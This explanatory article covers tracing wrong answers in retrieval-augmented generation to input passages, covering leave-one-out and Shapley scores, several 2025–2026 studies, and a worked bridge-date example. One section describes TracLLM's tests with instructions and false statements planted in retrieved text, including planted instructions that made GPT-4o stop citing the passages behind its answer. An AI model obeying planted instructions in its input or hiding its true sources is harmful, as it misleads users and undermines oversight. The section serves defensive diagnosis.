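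These patterns are only clues, because the town history could also score near zero if another passage repeats its date. The engineer can check this by scoring "1932" as the response, since a forward pass can compute the probability of any text, including an answer the model didn't generate. If removing every passage that gives 1932 barely changes the probability of "1932", the model probably didn't use them.

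A high score points the engineer to a passage but doesn't explain what went wrong. The passage may be false, or it may be correct and the model misread it, and the engineer has to read the passage to find out which.

The first fault is the hardest to see because attribution only scores passages in the input. If the brochure scores high, the engineer may conclude that it outweighed the town history, which the model never received. If the engineer then deletes the brochure, the model might just give another wrong date.

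To find a missing passage, the engineer has to search the document collection. If the town history isn't there, someone has to add it. If it is there but the retriever ranked it too low, the engineer can put it into the input by hand and generate a new answer. Better retrieval would fix the problem if the answer changes to 1932, but won't be enough on its own if the answer stays at 1934.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents. Its benchmark has faults planted in 23 files that an agent draws on, including knowledge-base articles and database descriptions. It is often hard to tell from the conversation alone whether information is outdated or missing, because the user corrects the agent in both cases. The paper recommends searching the files to find out.

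### When the retriever and the model disagree

Comparing influence scores with the retriever's own ranking can show whether the model uses the documents the retriever ranks highest. *RAG-E* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with ten retrieved documents per question. It ranks the documents by their estimated Shapley values for the response and counts two kinds of mismatch. In "wasted retrieval", the retriever's top document is fourth or lower by influence. In "noise distraction", the most influential document is fourth or lower in the retriever's ranking.

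The January 2026 version of the study gives these rates:

| Model | Questions | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Food safety | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | General | 51.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Food safety | 66.7% | 65.9% |

If influence were unrelated to the retriever's ranking, both rates would be 70%, because seven of the ten ranks count as a mismatch. Gemma's results on food safety are close to that, and the correlation between the two rankings is about zero.

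However, these rates don't mean that half of the answers were faulty, because neither count depends on whether the answer was correct. A model is right to ignore the top document if the retriever chose badly. The retrievers in this study relied heavily on words that also appeared in the question. A retriever like this could easily rank a report on Alder Bridge traffic above the town history.

Near-identical documents may also contribute, because they share the credit and the food-safety collection contains many of them. Removing duplicates slightly reduced wasted retrieval for both models, but noise distraction rose from 65.9% to 71.4% for Gemma and from 48.1% to 49.6% for Llama.

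Both models also tended to give more weight to documents near the start of the input. On the food-safety questions, Llama did so even after Randl and colleagues shuffled the documents. They had told the models in the prompt that the documents were in order of relevance, but they found the same preference in a small experiment without that statement. An engineer who suspects that the model ignored the town history can therefore move it to the front and generate the answer again.

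### What happens to the answer when a passage changes

LOO and Shapley scores measure the probability of a fixed response, so they don't directly show what the model would have written without a passage. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) instead generated a new answer after each change to the passages. They gave Qwen3-8B 200 HotpotQA questions with five passages each, and chose one passage per question to alter. Where possible, they chose one that the model reported using and that the dataset lists as support. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy.

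| Change | Correct answers | Grounding | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Passage removed | 28.5% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| No passages at all (separate run) | 22.0% | 0 | 0.68 |

The model reports which passages it used, and grounding is the share of those passages that come from articles the dataset lists as support. Confidence error is the gap between the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and its answer's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

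Removing one well-chosen passage halved the number of correct answers. In one case, the model correctly gave the population of a county as 9,984, but answered "Unknown" without the passage about that county. Replacing a passage, which keeps the input roughly the same length, did about as much damage as removing it, so the shorter input is unlikely to explain the loss. The drop in grounding is less informative, because the model can't report using a supporting passage that isn't there.

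GPT-5.2 was less sensitive. On 100 questions, its share of correct answers fell from 69% to 48% when the chosen passage was removed and to 49% when it was replaced. Both models often answered correctly without the chosen passage, either from the remaining passages or from memory.

A second copy had little effect on either model's answers, though it sometimes changed Qwen's stated confidence. For one question about two bands, Qwen gave the same correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 before the duplication and 0.5 after it.

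Jain and Vedam also removed two supporting passages together for 51 questions. They scored how closely the words of each answer matched the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The score fell by about 0.2 when either passage was missing and by 0.49 when both were. For seven questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer wrong. The paper calls this pattern complementary, but either passage was enough, as with the duplicates in the bridge example.

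The paper describes its results as "interventional sensitivity" rather than causal contribution in the strongest sense. Removing a passage also changes the length of the input and the distribution of attention, so some of the effect may be unrelated to the passage's content.

### Tracing a wrong answer to planted text

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model's input included a joke from Reddit. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such text in long inputs. To test it, they planted text that led a model to give a particular wrong answer. Some of this text was instructions to the model, and some was false statements added to a document collection. They knew where the planted text was, so they could count how much of it each method found.

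TracLLM searches by repeatedly dividing the input. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it first splits them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group. It keeps the five best groups, splits each in half, scores the ten new groups, and continues until every group is a single passage. This requires scoring at most 58 groups. Hierarchical attribution also discards low-scoring groups, but it does so only once.

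The program runs this search three times, each time with a different score:

- the LOO score, which it doubles before comparing it with the others
- the probability of the answer when the group is the only context
- a variant of the Shapley value that averages only the largest fifth of a group's effects, so that text that matters only in combination still scores high

Each passage then receives the highest of its three scores.

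The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, five planted texts and a list of the top five passages. These are the results for false statements in Natural Questions and planted instructions in MuSiQue:

| Method | False statements found | Seconds | Planted instructions found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 | 77% | 404 |
| Each passage tested alone | 87% | 1.8 | 77% | 4.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 83% | 180 | 60% | 411 |
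| Sampled Shapley values | 82% | 152 | 55% | 456 |
| LOO | 24% | 33 | 13% | 192 |

A planted instruction sometimes spanned two passages, so a list of five passages couldn't always include all the planted text. But in the MuSiQue test, 94% of the passages on TracLLM's lists contained planted text.

Each planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so the five acted as duplicates and LOO did badly. For the same reason, testing each passage alone worked almost as well as TracLLM, and it took about 1% as long. LOO would probably do much better on an error caused by a single bad passage.

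Testing each passage on its own works less well in other settings. When each question had one planted false text, TracLLM found it in 92% of cases and the simpler test found it in 78%. When the wrong answer depended on two false texts together, TracLLM found 91% of these texts and the simpler test found 36%. That experiment used GPT-4o-mini and compared the wording of newly generated answers instead of their probabilities.

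Asking a model to name the passages behind an answer is also fast, but planted text can make this method less reliable. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o identified 88% of the false texts this way, but only 50% when those texts also included an instruction not to cite them.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether removing the suspected passages changed the answer. They planted three false texts per question, removed the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest, and generated a new answer. The table shows how often the planted answer appeared:

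| Dataset | Before removal | After removal | With nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 19% | 17% |
| MS MARCO | 39% | 16% | 9% |

For planted instructions, the rate fell from between 77% and 96% to between 0% and 3%.

This is better evidence than a ranking because the model's answers changed. However, it shows only that the planted answer usually disappeared, and the new answer could also be wrong. The program removed five passages when only three texts were planted, so it may also have deleted useful ones.

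If there are more bad passages than the list can hold, the program can repeat the search and removal until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 rounds on average.

The success rates may be lower for ordinary errors, because planted text is written to determine the answer, while an outdated brochure might only make a wrong date somewhat more likely. The method also helps only after someone notices that the answer is wrong. A search took about 1.5 to 11 minutes, depending on the dataset, on a server with four A100 processors. That is acceptable for investigating a complaint but too slow for live use.

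### Why a less likely answer may stay the same

Removing a passage with a high LOO score may not change the answer. If a model always writes the most likely token, its answer changes only when another token becomes more likely than the original. Suppose removing a passage lowers the probability of "1934" from 0.90 to 0.30, and the remaining probability is spread over other dates, none above 0.20. The passage's score is 1.1, but the model still writes "1934".

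Conversely, removing a passage with a small score can change the answer. If "1934" has a probability of 0.48 and "1932" has 0.46, removing a passage might change these to 0.42 and 0.52. The passage's score is only 0.13, but the answer changes from "1934" to "1932". A program that kept only passages with large scores would miss this passage.

Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary for the same input. With such a system, the engineer should generate several answers before and after the removal. If "1934" appears in 12 of 20 answers before and 1 of 20 after, the removal very probably made a difference, but a fall from 12 to 9 could easily be chance. The engineer also has to compare the answers by meaning, since the wording can change while the error stays.

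### A wrong date, step by step

These checks work best together. Suppose the information service gave the opening date as 1934, using a model with 70 billion parameters and 40 retrieved passages. The engineer first searches the retrieved passages for "1932" and finds it in the town history, which rules out the first fault.

Next, the engineer groups the copies. The brochure's sentence about the opening also appears on four web pages, so the engineer treats all five passages as one source, which leaves 36 sources. If the engineer has found every copy, repetition cannot be the reason for a low score.

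A proxy model with 8 billion parameters then scores the sources in nine groups of four. The engineer keeps the two groups that score highest for "1934", and also the lowest-scoring group, because a passage that supports 1932 should score negative. This makes the other 24 sources less suspicious but doesn't rule them out, since the target model may depend on different text than the proxy does.

The target model now scores the remaining twelve sources one at a time, with everything else still in the input. This ensures that the scores describe the model that made the mistake and the context in which it made it. Three of the sources have a clear effect:

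| Source removed | Probability of "1934" | Probability of "1932" | LOO score for "1934" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
| Brochure and its copies | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| Report on repairs in 1934 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| Town history | 0.92 | 0.03 | −0.4 |

The town history has a negative score, so it did affect the model's output. It made the correct date more likely, but the brochure had a larger effect.

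Without caching, these steps take about 500 units of work, where one unit means running the large model over one passage. Exact scores for all 36 sources would take 1,400 units. Computing the exact scores may be simpler for a single complaint, but the saving becomes useful with hundreds.

The engineer then removes the brochure and its copies and runs the model again, and the new answer is 1932. As a control, the engineer restores them and instead removes five unrelated passages of similar length. The answer is again 1934, so shortening the input probably didn't cause the change to 1932. If removing the brochure and its copies hadn't changed the answer, the engineer would have looked for another copy or run the model without any passages to see whether it had learned that date in training.

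Removal shows that the answer depends on these passages but not that the date came from them. To test that, the engineer puts them back, changes 1934 to 1935 in every copy, and generates the answer again. This is the same idea as the fact-substitution test for answers from memory. The result could be any of three dates:

| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1935 | The model takes the date from the brochure or one of its copies |
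| 1934 | The model remembers the date or finds it in another passage |
| 1932 | The brochure's date wins only when something else also suggests it, such as the repair report |

In this example, the new answer is 1935. The engineer now has good evidence that the brochure's text supplied the wrong date, but still can't tell which of the five copies the model used.

The engineer has to know from another source, such as the council's records, that 1934 is wrong, because none of these steps shows it. The steps also don't show which repair is best. Deleting the brochure would fix this answer, but the brochure may be the only document that gives the bridge museum's opening hours. Correcting the date in all five passages would be safer, but the engineer should still run other questions afterwards to see whether their answers have changed.

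### Do the scores save engineers time?

No controlled study seems to have measured whether engineers fix RAG systems faster, or whether users are better at judging answers, when they can see LOO scores. The nearest evidence is a study by Cheng and colleagues of eleven people who used a visual debugging tool. The tool showed how the retriever ranked pieces of text and how these related to the answer, but not LOO scores.

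Each participant chose three questions, looked for problems in the answers of a system based on Llama 3 70B, and tried to improve those answers. On average, they rated their own success at 16.7 out of 20, and one estimated that the tool made finding documents at least 80% more efficient. But no comparison group worked without the tool, and the researchers didn't independently check the participants' fixes.

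Randl and colleagues mention a short paper by Sudhi and colleagues (2025) that used leave-one-out changes to explain both the retriever and the model. Users found the explanations plausible, but Sudhi and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to what the system had done.

A better study would give engineers wrong answers with known causes, show the attribution scores to half of the engineers, and compare how long each group took and how many causes it correctly identified. In some cases, the cause should be that the retriever never returned the needed passage, because the scores could then lead engineers to blame the wrong document.
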